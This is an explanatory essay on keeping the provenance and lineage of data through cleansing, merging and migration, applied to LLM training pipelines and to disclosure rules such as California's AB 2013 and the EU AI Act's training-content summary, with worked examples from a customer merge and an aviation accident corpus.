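# Keeping and checking the origin of training data through cleansing, deduplication and format conversion

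## How moving and cleaning data can lose the record of its origin

Data provenance is the record of where a data item came from and what people and programs have done to it since. The item may be as small as one telephone number or as large as a collection of web pages. A clerk who finds a wrong figure can use the record to trace it to the system that produced it, and an auditor can use it to test a claim about where a dataset originated. In *Data Provenance*, a talk at Waterloo, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) observed that this record typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform databases, and that the loss was already acute in some scientific databases.

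Text for training large language models is copied and transformed in the same ways, but at far greater scale. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb, a collection of refined web text, holds up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 44 terabytes. It also reports that major developers keep the origins of their training data secret, partly for commercial reasons. Loss is a separate obstacle from secrecy, because a developer that chooses to open its files, or is required to by law, can hand over only what its processing steps recorded.

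Lineage is the part of provenance that links each output item to the input items it came from. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, including Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) in *Provenance in Databases*, a survey of the theory, and Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows*. The narrower sense is worth keeping because the links and the processing history can be lost separately. A company may know that it ran a certain cleaning program over its customer file in March but not know which old rows went into each new one. Or it may have a complete table matching old row numbers to new ones but have lost the program.

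An audit trail is a time-ordered, protected record of who or what changed which data, when and how. Each entry records an event, which can cover any amount of data. For example, "Job 14 started at 02:10 under the administrator's account, read three rows and wrote one" is a valid entry, but it doesn't give the lineage unless it also identifies the rows. A table matching input row numbers to output row numbers gives the lineage, but an auditor can put little trust in it if anyone could have edited it.

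Engineers often protect either kind of record with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing any bit of the data changes the hash. If two copies of a file have the same hash, people can treat them as identical, so matching hashes are good evidence that a move did not change the file. A hash helps much less once somebody has cleaned the file, because removing even a single space produces a new hash with no visible relation to the old one.

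### A migration of three customer records

A migration moves data permanently from one system to another, usually cleansing and converting it on the way. Cleansing means correcting, normalising, redacting or removing data to improve its quality. Database engineers call the usual procedure extract, transform and load. The extract step copies data out of the source systems, normally into a holding area called staging. The transform step puts everything into one layout, cleans it, and merges records that describe the same thing. The load step writes the result into the destination, after which the organisation can switch the old systems off.

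Suppose a company is replacing its billing system and its web shop with a single customer database, and that the extract step has copied out these three records:

| Record | System | Name | Telephone | Email | Last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 | Billing | SMITH, ANNA | 020 7946 0101 | (blank) | 4 March 2019 |
| S-204 | Web shop | Anna Smith | +44 20 7946 0101 | anna@example.org | 11 June 2022 |
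| S-391 | Web shop | anna smith | (blank) | ANNA@example.org | 20 January 2023 |

The transform step first normalises. It puts names in the order first name, surname, with initial capitals; it writes telephone numbers in international form without spaces, and email addresses in lower case. Then it looks for records of the same customer, which it takes to be records where the names agree and either the telephone number or the email address agrees too. S-204 therefore ties the other two together, although B-17 and S-391 have nothing in common but a name. For each field, the program takes the value from the most recently changed record in which that field is not blank. The load step writes one row:

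| Customer | Name | Telephone | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-1 | Anna Smith | +442079460101 | anna@example.org |

C-1 is tidier than any of the three records it replaces, but it omits where its data came from. Nobody can tell from it how many records were merged, or whether the billing system ever held this customer. The telephone number came from the web shop under the rule just described, but billing had the same number, so the row would look the same if it had come from there. It also doesn't show that the last change to a record holding that number was in 2022. The merge may even have been a mistake, since B-17 might belong to a mother and S-391 to a daughter of the same name. The gaps in those two records were the clues to this, and the merge filled them in. If the company had to delete everything that reached it through the web shop, it would have to guess whether to delete C-1.

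Some of this loss is inherent in the steps. Normalisation can turn many inputs into the same output. For example, "SMITH, ANNA" and "anna smith" both become "Anna Smith", and the original form can't be recovered from the output alone. The same is true of the records that were merged. But while the job was running, the program had in memory all three record numbers and a record of which one supplied each field. Three lines in a side table would have preserved the lineage, and a copy of the original records would have preserved the rest.

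Cheney and colleagues distinguish two approaches to tracing where data came from. In the eager approach, engineers alter the transformation so that it carries annotations to the output, which takes more running time and storage. In the lazy approach, nobody stores anything extra, and when a question comes up, someone works out the origin from the source data, the output and the transformation. Lazy tracing adds little overhead and works on systems that nobody can modify, but it fails once the source data is gone. It would work for C-1 as long as the billing system and the web shop, or copies of their data, still existed, but the usual purpose of a migration is to retire the old systems. The intermediate results may be missing too, because some pipelines transform rows as they load them instead of storing a staging table after each step.

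### What medicines regulators ask of a migration

Companies that test and make medicines met this problem early, because an inspector may want to know how a laboratory arrived at a figure long after the instrument's software has gone out of use. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published its expectations in *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018). GXP refers to the "good practice" rules that govern areas such as laboratories, clinical trials and manufacturing.

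The guidance gives the example of the number 3.5, which is meaningless without metadata (data that describe other data) showing that it is 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, with J Smith's name and the date 1 July 2014. The agency regards such metadata, including the audit trail, as an integral part of the original record. On this view, a migration that transfers every number correctly but drops the names and dates fails to preserve the record.

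The MHRA defines migration more narrowly than the engineers do, as moving stored data from one durable location to another. The format may change, but the content and meaning may not. The procedure should have a stated rationale, a robust design and validation, and the transfer should have an audit trail. A copy in a different file format may replace the original if it keeps the metadata and audit trail needed to reconstruct its history. Merging Anna Smith's records would hardly count as migration in this sense. It looks more like what the agency calls data processing, for which it expects a record of which parameters the user chose and who did the work. The retained records should also allow someone to reconstruct every run, including runs whose output nobody used. An organisation that cleans data while moving it would seem to need the records for both migration and processing.

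The guidance differs most from ordinary data cleaning in how it handles exclusion. A laboratory may exclude a measurement only with a documented scientific justification, and it should keep the excluded measurement with the original data set, in a form that lets a reviewer check the decision. A migration of customer data that followed the same principle would keep B-17 and S-391 and mark them as merged.

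MHRA asks that audit trails record who did what, when and why, without overwriting the original entry. Ordinary users should not be able to switch the trail off, and an administrator who does so should leave a record of it. The agency also warns against combining several operations into one transaction, since the system records the user and the time only when the user saves. A bulk load of a million rows raises a similar concern, because a log may show it as a single event.

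The agency wants effort in proportion to the risk to patients, not perfect records. It does not expect routine forensic checking. For old systems that have no audit trail, it accepts log books or other controls if the organisation can prove that these work.

For laboratory studies, an advisory document from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has taken precedence over the 2018 guidance since September 2021. The older guidance continues as a supplement, according to MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018), a web page that the agency updated that month. MHRA led the drafting of the OECD document, according to its *Updated data integrity requirements for GLP Monitoring Programme members* (2021). For clinical trials, the international guideline is ICH E6. In *Good Data Governance Practice Updates*, Grandinetti, Rastegar and Fisher (2024), officials of the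 US, Canadian and UK regulators, presented its third revision while it was still a draft. They listed metadata, audit trails and structured approaches to data transfer and migration among the elements of data governance.

They also reported that inspectors had found one trial database whose audit trail did not show deletions, a kind of change that leaves no other trace. In another case, the trial database and its audit trail contained patients' full dates of birth, hospital numbers and home postcodes, although the patients had agreed only to the use of pseudonymised data. The repair included scripts that edited the audit trail. The draft allowed such edits in rare circumstances, if someone keeps a log of the change and the reason for it. So there can be a legitimate reason to remove part of a provenance record, and keeping such a log is one way to avoid hiding the removal.

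### How a step treats its inputs

Regulators say what a record of origin should contain, but how hard it is to produce depends on how the data was transformed. Cui and Widom (2003), in *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations*, studied how to trace an item in a data warehouse (a central store that combines data from many systems) back to its source items, through steps that range from simple algebra to complicated cleansing procedures. They sorted the steps by how each treats its input. A dispatcher handles each input item separately and produces zero or more outputs from it. An aggregator divides its input into groups and produces an output from each group. Any other step is a black box, and without further information we can only safely say that any of its outputs may depend on the entire input.

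Ikeda, Park and Widom (2011), in *Provenance for Generalized Map and Reduce Workflows*, later gave definitions for map and reduce functions, the two building blocks of a common style of large-scale data processing, and noted that both fit into the earlier scheme. A map function *M* satisfies

M(I) = ⋃ M({i}), over all items i in the input I,

so that running it on the whole input gives the same result as running it on each item separately and pooling the outputs. The lineage of an output is then the one item that produced it. A reduce function satisfies the same equation with groups *G* in place of single items, where a group contains all the items that share a key, and the lineage of an output is its group.

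In the customer migration, normalising is a dispatcher and merging is an aggregator. The records to be merged arrive without a group key, as can also happen with training data, so the program groups them by comparing them with one another. Whether B-17 and S-391 belong together depends on the presence of S-204. Unless the program stores the group numbers, recovering them later requires repeating the comparison on the full set.

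In lineage tracking, a program is a "black box" when nobody knows how its output rows correspond to its input rows, however well people understand the program otherwise. A short script that reads a whole file and writes another can be one. A neural network that scores web pages for quality may be impossible to explain, but if it scores each page alone, it is a dispatcher, and its lineage is trivial to record. Tracing through a black box is inherently difficult, according to the dissertation *Supporting fine-grained database lineage tracking*. Its remedy is to instrument the program's binary code so that tracing works from outside the database.

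Correct lineage does not always let someone reproduce an output. Ikeda and colleagues show this with a workflow that extracts film ratings from tweets, takes the median rating for each film, and then counts how many films have each good median. One tweet gives both *Inception* and *Twilight* an 8, and two more give *Twilight* a 2 and a 5. The medians are 8 for *Inception* and 5 for *Twilight*, so the workflow reports one film with a median of 8, and the lineage of that result is the first tweet. Rerunning the workflow on that tweet alone leaves out the two lower ratings for *Twilight*, so its median also becomes 8 and the workflow reports two films instead of one.

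Replaying a correct record of origin can provably give a mismatch only when a step that makes several outputs from one input (or one group) comes before at least two grouping steps whose earlier results can change as more input arrives. Storing the intermediate results and filtering the rerun against them prevents the mismatch. A pipeline that splits web pages into passages, removes duplicates, and then balances topics by count can have this structure, so an auditor who replays it on a sample may get a mismatch even when the record is correct.

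### Why a row exists and where its values came from

Lineage lists the inputs but not what each one did. In *Why and Where* (2001), Buneman, Khanna and Tan distinguished two meanings of origin. The why-provenance of an output is the source data that influenced whether the output exists, and its where-provenance is the place or places in the source that it was taken from.

Cheney and colleagues use a travel database to explain the difference between lineage, why-provenance and where-provenance. One table lists agencies with their telephone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and telephone number of every agency that offers boat tours. The result includes BayTours, which has boat tours to Santa Cruz and Monterey. The lineage of the BayTours row consists of the agency record and both tour records, although either tour would have been enough to include the row. Why-provenance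 records this by listing two alternatives, {agency, Santa Cruz tour} and {agency, Monterey tour}. Each is called a witness, a set of source records sufficient to put the row in the result. Where-provenance identifies the source cell from which a value was copied. For the telephone number, this is the telephone cell of the agency record. It doesn't include the tours because they supplied no part of the number, even though the row depends on at least one of them.

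Another kind of provenance, how-provenance, expresses the derivation as a polynomial. For BayTours it would be *a·s + a·m*, where *a* stands for the agency and *s* and *m* for the two tours. Multiplication means that the query used the records together, and addition means that either combination was enough to produce the result.

The formal definitions cover a limited set of query operations that doesn't include a merge that picks the newest value, but the same distinctions can be applied to C-1. Its lineage is all three old records. S-204 is a witness by itself because it alone would have produced the same name, number and email address. In the actual merge, the name and email address came from S-391 and the number came from S-204. The billing record is part of the lineage but supplied none of these values, so there are two defensible answers to whether C-1 "came from" the billing system,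 and an auditor who asks has to specify which sense is meant.

Where-provenance tracks copying, so the value in the output must equal the value in the source cell. Cleansing breaks this condition whenever it changes a value. In C-1, the program changed the capitals in the name and the email and removed the spaces from the number, so strictly speaking it copied nothing. A usable record has to name both the source cell and the change. Cheney and colleagues show that where-provenance also depends on how the query is phrased. The boat-tour query can take the agency's name from either table, which gives identical results but different where-provenance. Even an accurate description of what a step does may therefore be too little to establish which cell a value came from, and an auditor may need the code that ran.

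### From web crawl to training batch

The steps that turn web pages into training data fall into the same classes. A crawler stores each capture (one retrieval of a web address at a particular time) in a WARC archive file, along with the address, the time and the headers the server sent. Text extraction removes menus and markup from each page separately, so it is a dispatcher, as are language detection, redaction of personal details and most quality filters. A blocklist filter also handles pages separately, but under the rule for set difference that Cheney and colleagues take from Cui and Widom, the lineage of each page that passes includes the whole blocklist, so an auditor would need the version of the list that was used. Deduplication is an aggregator because it finds groups of identical or near-identical items and keeps one item to represent each group. If a language model then rewrites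 documents, it handles them one at a time, but the wording also draws on what the model learned in training, and to that extent the step is a black box. Mixing selects documents from several collections in chosen proportions, and it can work as a dispatcher once the proportions and random seed are fixed. Tokenisation, another dispatcher, turns each text into a list of integers. Packing joins these lists and cuts them into sequences of fixed length. It is an imperfect fit for the aggregator class because a sequence can combine parts of several documents, but a long document can also be split across sequences. Start and end positions are enough to record what packing did. Batching then groups the shuffled sequences for the training program, which receives rows of integers without web addresses unless every earlier step has passed the addresses along.

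## Deciding what a check of origin must establish

How far a pipeline needs to carry the web addresses depends on what someone will later want to know. A request to "verify the origin of the training data" can mean at least five different questions, and a record that is enough to answer one may not help with another.

| Question | What the record must identify | Record needed | Is a description of the dataset enough? |
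|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this item? | Each document or passage | A searchable index of the final training data | Only if it names a public dataset that the developer used whole |
| Where did this item come from? | Each document or passage | Lineage from the item back to a capture or a supplied file | Only if every item came from one source |
| On what terms did the developer obtain it? | Each source on the date of collection, sometimes each work | The licence, contract or site instructions, linked to the items | Only if the same terms cover everything |
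| Has the developer removed everything from a withdrawn source? | Every item made from that source | Lineage from the source forward to all its outputs, and a log of deletions | No, because other datasets may hold copies |
| Did the developer train on anything it has not disclosed? | Everything the training program read | A complete inventory tied to the training run | No |

Suppose an author wants to find out whether a developer trained on an essay she published on her own website. She needs an index of the training data to search. One match is enough to show that the developer did. If she finds none, how much that tells her depends on how complete the index is and what counts as a match. Hashes find only exact copies, and a search for identical strings misses paraphrases and translations (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). She doesn't need the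 developer's index if the developer names a fixed version of a public dataset and used all of it, because she can then search the dataset herself.

The index may confirm that the essay is in the corpus without showing how it got there. It could have come from her site, a magazine that reprinted it, or a collection compiled by someone else. Finding out requires lineage from the stored text back to a capture. If she withdraws the essay, the developer has to follow the same links in the other direction to find every passage or rewritten version made from it. This is harder than tracing one item back, which needs only that item's links, because any item that has lost its address will not turn up in the search. Deleting the text from the corpus also does not change a model already trained on it, and Shen and colleagues note that methods for removing what a model has learned carry no guarantee.

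A record of terms needs a date as well as a source. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) explains that companies in the European Union may mine text and data from works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has opted out in machine-readable form. A common way to opt out is robots.txt, a file in which a site gives instructions to crawlers. Sites can change that file, so the record should include its contents at the time of capture. Research organisations have a separate exception with no opt-out, so it also matters who collected the data and why. Stober and Dornis argue that neither exception covers the training of generative models, while in the United States two district courts have ruled for Anthropic and Meta in cases about copying books. With the law this unsettled, one judgment could make a field containing only "permitted" worthless, whereas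 a record of the actual terms can be reassessed.

Undisclosed data is the hardest case. Suppose a developer hands over corpus A, with an address for every document, but trained on both A and B. Every check of A will succeed. Shen and colleagues distinguish between precision, whether the developer used the disclosed data, and recall, whether the disclosed data is all that it used. Testing recall from outside is very difficult because the auditor has to guess what B contains before looking for signs of it in the model. Some researchers hope to use cryptographic proofs to provide evidence about the training run itself instead.

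### Describing data and giving access to it

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels by what the developer provides. Level 1a is information about the dataset, such as its size, source types, and cleaning methods, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. Level 1b describes the supply chain: who collected the data and when, with what consent or licence, and through which vendors. Level 2 is access to the data. At 2a, an outsider can submit a document and learn whether the dataset contains it. At 2b, the developer gives access to part of the data, and at 2c, to all of it.

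They then match each aim of transparency policy with the least disclosure that could serve it. Level 1a is enough for a customer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data. Someone checking whether a model's training data included their name and likeness needs 2a, as does a copyright holder. An auditor testing whether the data represents some population needs a large random sample or the whole set. But the laws they examined mostly require descriptions, and they found none that mandates 2a. They call this mismatch the specification gap.

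Checking a disclosure often requires more access than the disclosure provides. If a developer answers "no" to a query at level 2a, only someone with the training data can confirm the answer. Prompting the model isn't enough, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it.

Shen and colleagues say that full access would also provide levels 1a, 2a and 2b, but they do not list 1b. The documents alone may not show where they came from.

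### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The commentary site Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they used synthetic data. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, but exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. It does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

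One topic is whether the developer cleaned or otherwise processed the data, and why. An answer would give a little of the processing history but no lineage.

Shen and colleagues trace how the bill became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. After industry objections, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges in place of counts. The resulting disclosures are also vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists public data, partner data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative services, acknowledging that datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. The essayist could not tell from OpenAI's four categories whether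 her site was among the "public" sources.

Their second complaint is that the statute names no agency to enforce it and has no procedure for auditing the summaries. Enforcement would probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties cannot collect these penalties, and they can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, which is harder to show than harm from the training itself. Shen and colleagues draw a parallel with American food labels. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the two agencies responsible stopped checking by random sampling. California may do better, since its Justice Department has, according to Popular AI, asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty.

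Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech, is too vague and takes trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and no court has finally decided whether it is constitutional.

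### The European Union's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary from every provider of a general-purpose AI model, a category that includes large language models. The form it must take is set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It demands more than AB 2013 about some sources and very little about others:

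- **Public datasets.** The provider names and links each "large" one, meaning one that holds more than 3% of all the public-dataset material of its type, such as text or images. A general description covers the rest. A provider that used a hundred text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them.
- **Licensed data.** The provider confirms that it has licences and ticks the types of content.
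- **Other private datasets.** The provider names the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **Scraped data.** The provider names its crawlers, gives the collection period, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The template also covers user data and synthetic data, but it does not require the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works. The European Commission thinks such a list would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires.

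The specification gap is arguably wider under the AI Act than in California. California defends AB 2013 as requiring factual information that helps people compare products, and a description of the data may be enough for that. The AI Act's summary has the more ambitious purpose of helping copyright holders and others exercise and enforce their rights, and a copyright holder normally has to start from a particular work.

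The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and if they cannot supply some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they may state and justify the gap. A lost record can therefore be an acceptable excuse for older models. The notice contains no such general exception for newer ones, although providers may answer "not known" for the dates when someone else collected a public dataset.

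Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. For training data, the notice says that the AI Office will check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the provider used specific content.

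In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for providers' public summaries of training content for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not presented as a summary. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded each document on 242 measures of transparency and usefulness. The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. A document can score well without letting a reader trace the data. Bria AI's summary received 87% and 95%, although its model was trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

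### A list of domains and an author's query

A large provider that trained on pages scraped from a million domains must list 100,000 of them, while a small company with the same crawl would list 1,000. To produce the large provider's list, a program reads the domain from each document's address, adds up the content for each domain and keeps the top tenth by size. The crawler's log could supply the sizes, but the template covers only domains whose content the provider used, so the program also needs the addresses of the documents that remained after filtering. If an earlier step removed those addresses, the provider can't reliably tell which domains belong on the list.

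Now the author asks about her essay. Her own site ranks 640,000th, so it is on neither list, although the provider may have used every page of it. The magazine that reprinted the essay ranks 300th and is on both lists, but that doesn't show whether the crawler fetched this page or whether a filter later removed it. Answering her question requires an index of documents, which should hold both addresses and text. With only addresses, she could look up the two pages she knows about but would miss a third copy on a site she has never heard of, while a text-only index would let her find the essay but not the site it came from.

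The provider could publish the list of domains and then delete the addresses. The list would remain accurate and the provider would have met this part of the template, but it could no longer answer the author. For domains outside the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. This is voluntary, and a provider would need only a full list of domains to do it, not an index of documents. The answer would help the author more with her own site, where everything is hers, than with a magazine that publishes thousands of writers.

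A provider that trained on a snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web captures, treats the snapshot as a public dataset. It names the snapshot if it is large, but doesn't have to list the domains in it. If the snapshot is named, the author can check whether it contains her page. But if the provider used only part of the snapshot, the template requires only a description of the general approach to the selection, which may not show whether her page was included.

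### The case against disclosure

Developers have reasons to resist even summaries. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI told the court its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. This is a fair answer for a summary as general as OpenAI's, but a complete list of documents would reveal much about how a developer selects its data.

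An index that anyone can search also raises a privacy problem. If a dataset came from a forum for people with a certain illness, confirming that it contains someone's posts would reveal something about their health. Finer records also take more space. Shen and colleagues note that tracking use down to exact sequences of text might require very large lookup tables.

Legal exposure may be the strongest deterrent to detailed disclosure. In November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors brought three lawsuits over books allegedly pirated to train xAI's model Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. A detailed disclosure could give such plaintiffs evidence. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for disclosing too little to the risk of a copyright or privacy claim.

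Most of these objections are to publishing the record, and a developer could meet them by keeping it confidential and showing it only to an auditor. Confidentiality would not remove the fear of lawsuits, because a court can order a developer to produce what it has kept. In one case against OpenAI, a US court has allowed data owners to inspect training data. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has some incentive not to create the record.

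European copyright law makes it harder for developers to keep a record of origin. According to Stober and Dornis, the exception for commercial text and data mining lets a developer retain its copies of works only for as long as the mining requires. The developer could probably keep addresses, dates and licence terms, because these are not copies of the works. But lazy tracing no longer works once the developer has deleted the pages, so the pipeline has to store the links as it runs.

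## Cleansing and the merging of fields

A pipeline can store the web address of every item and still lose the origin of what the item contains. Cleansing changes spellings, fills blanks, replaces categories and deletes passages, but leaves the address unchanged. The address may then point to a page or record that never contained some of the item's current values.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) describes a database of aviation accidents whose builder tracked provenance carefully and documented its limits. The database merges records from 128 source codes into 279,485 occurrences. A source code stands for one published feed, usually from a national accident investigator or aviation authority, and an occurrence is one aircraft's involvement in an event. For each occurrence, the database keeps one provenance row per contributing source, with the identifier and web address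 of that source's record. The 290,957 provenance rows do not record which source supplied which field.

### What each operation discards

Normalising a value need not lose anything. To match records, FlightFinder puts aircraft registration marks in capitals and deletes everything except letters and digits, so a missing hyphen doesn't prevent a match. But it uses the result only for matching and publishes the mark as it appears in the source. The customer migration could have treated "SMITH, ANNA" the same way by adding one more column.

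FlightFinder handles countries less carefully. The program takes the country from the source's country field if it can. Otherwise, for most national authorities, it assumes the authority's country, and as a last resort it reads the country of registration from the prefix of the registration mark. At least 18,619 occurrences got their country this last way. An aircraft registered in France that crashed in Kenya could therefore appear under France, in the same column as actual crash locations. The program also never fills in the country for the current feed of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US investigator. As a result, the occurrences attributed to the United States drop from 45,305 in the 1970s to 536 in the 2010s, which someone who had only the table might mistake for an improvement in safety.

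Overwriting loses the history of a value. FlightFinder fetches each source again at intervals from daily to quarterly and updates the existing row. If an investigator revises a death toll after the final report, the new figure replaces the old one, and the row keeps only the time of the last write. MHRA's rule that an audit trail must not overwrite the original entry would forbid this. Comparing two frozen releases of the corpus would reveal some revisions, but if a figure changed twice between them, the intermediate value would be lost. History is also missing from the table of proposed merges, where the columns for who decided each merge and when are empty in all 4,068 rows.

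Mapping local categories to a common list is many-to-one, so the original categories can't be recovered from the output. FlightFinder accepts three categories (accident, incident and combat loss) and turns everything else into "accident". That includes blanks and "serious incident", which is a separate class in the international rules on accident investigation. As a result, 99.17% of occurrences are labelled accidents, which Kolomiiets calls "a property of the mapping, not of aviation". The corpus keeps neither the original category nor the category from any record overridden in a merge, so researchers can't use it to count how often two authorities classified the same crash differently. An extra column for each contributing record's category would have prevented this, and Kolomiiets lists it as future work.

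Some values come from no source field, because a language model filled gaps using the accident narratives. All 78,710 figures for the number of people on board came from the model, as did at least 16,613 values for the phase of flight and 26,722 for the type of event. Where no source gives a death toll, the model may have supplied that too. The published files don't mark which values came from the model, so a user who wants only what the authorities recorded can ignore the column for people on board but can't reliably separate recorded values from the model's in the other affected columns.

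### Removing one source from FlightFinder

FlightFinder fills other gaps from competing records of the same occurrence. It ranks its sources, with national investigators above compilations such as the Aviation Safety Network (ASN), and keeps the record from the highest-ranked source. It then fills that record's blank fields from the other records, in the order it processed them. The exception is the hull-loss flag, which marks a destroyed or written-off aircraft and is "yes" if any of the records reports a loss.

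A user may well need to remove the ASN records later, because Kolomiiets found no usable licence for them. They come from ASN's user-contributed wiki, and the copyright link on the site leads to a missing page. FlightFinder records that it has no licence for them. Most of its other licence entries do not state terms either. Of the 128 codes, 107 have only the publisher's name in the licence field, and just 15 name recognisable terms.

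Kolomiiets supplies a two-line filter for the purpose. It deletes every ASN row from the provenance table, then every occurrence left with no source. This removes 24,797 rows and 21,217 occurrences and leaves 258,268 occurrences. But 3,580 of those had an ASN row beside another source's. In 25 of them the ASN record was the winner, having tied with another low-ranked compilation and arrived first. In the others a higher-ranked record won, and any blank in it may now hold a value copied from ASN. (Kolomiiets counts the 25 in addition to the 3,580, but the totals leave room for only 3,580 altogether.)

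An invented occurrence shows what goes wrong:

| Field | Investigator's record | ASN's record | Published value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 May 1998 | 3 May 1998 | 3 May 1998 | Investigator |
| Operator | (blank) | Example Air | Example Air | ASN |
| Deaths | 2 | 3 | 2 | Investigator |
| Hull loss | No | Yes | Yes | Both, by the "any record" rule |

FlightFinder publishes the fourth column but not the fifth. The filter deletes the ASN provenance row but doesn't change the published values. The remaining row then attributes "Example Air" to the investigator, who never named an operator, so the filter turns an incomplete record into a false one. The hull-loss flag is also wrong, and checking the investigator's record for blanks would not reveal the error, because that field was never blank.

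With record-level lineage, the user can still apply a cruder remedy and delete all 24,797 occurrences that have an ASN row, but this loses 3,580 events that another source also described. Or the user can follow the web address of each winning record and blank every field that the page doesn't support. This is lazy tracing, and it goes wrong if the source has revised or withdrawn the page. The published files don't help, because they contain no field values from individual source records.

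### Tracing each value to its field

The lineage of the invented occurrence is {investigator's record, ASN's record}, and it would be the same if the investigator had supplied the operator and ASN the date. Removing a source's values requires their where-provenance. *Language-integrated provenance* (2016) describes a programming-language design that records this by attaching a triple (*R*, *f*, *i*) to each value, giving the source table *R*, the field *f* and the row *i*. For the operator, the triple could be (ASN, operator, 5120). Only the system that runs the query can create these triples, so a programmer cannot attach an invented one. If FlightFinder had a column of these triples for each field, the user could blank "Example Air" and keep the date and the death toll.

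The triple doesn't work for the hull-loss flag, because the program computed that value and copied it from nowhere. In *Provenance Traces* (2008), copied values keep their annotations and every other result gets the symbol ⊥, meaning that it has no where-provenance. *A Core Calculus for Provenance* (2013) describes a richer annotation that stores the expression which produced the value. For the flag, it would be

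or(investigator.hull_loss, ASN.hull_loss).

A program can drop the second term and recompute the flag as "no" if somebody kept the investigator's value. Similarly, a source column can help restore a discarded value only if that value was kept. If a third record had also named an operator, but the program read it after ASN's, blanking the ASN value would not restore the third record's value. The program would need a stored copy of each source record to do that.

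The column would have taken little storage. Only 10,757 occurrences have more than one source, and for the rest the single provenance row already identifies the source of every copied value. With about twenty fields per occurrence, a side table for the merged occurrences would need some 215,000 rows, fewer than the provenance rows FlightFinder already stores. It would also need to mark the values that the language model supplied.

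The NASA Exoplanet Archive, which covers planets outside the solar system, fills gaps in a similar way but keeps the source of individual values. Its main table has over 38,000 rows, one for each published set of measurements of a planet, and a composite table reduces these to one row per planet, according to *The NASA Exoplanet Archive and Exoplanet Follow-up Observing Program* (2025). The composite row starts from a default publication and takes missing values from the most precise alternative. If no publication gives a planet's mass or radius, the archive calculates it. The archive's column list, *API PS columns*, includes reference columns for individual values, such as the orbital period and the radius, and a column for the kind of mass estimate. Users can exclude calculated masses by filtering on the reference column, according to the archive's *About the Planetary Systems Composite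 Planet Data Table*. The archive warns that a composite row may not be self-consistent, because its values can come from different studies. The merge left the main table intact, so users can go back to the separate sets of measurements.

### Notices and author names in text corpora

Most training text has no separate fields for its author or licence. This information appears in the text itself, as a byline, a page footer or a comment at the top of a program, and cleaning tools treat much of it as boilerplate. Kaser and Lemire (2007), in *Removing Manually Generated Boilerplate from Electronic Texts*, studied the preambles and epilogues of Project Gutenberg's free e-books and described such passages as templates containing metadata. Their method identifies boilerplate by how often it recurs across documents. This is a sensible test for clutter, but it can also flag legal notices, which recur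 more than almost anything else because people copy standard wording.

Newer pipelines use related rules. The system in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) drops page footers and blocks of text that recur on, for example, more than half of an institution's pages. A licence that covers a whole website would usually appear in a footer or repeated block of this kind. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news coverage, removed author information and advertisements from articles. This was reasonable because a byline contributes nothing to an analysis of how an article presents an issue.

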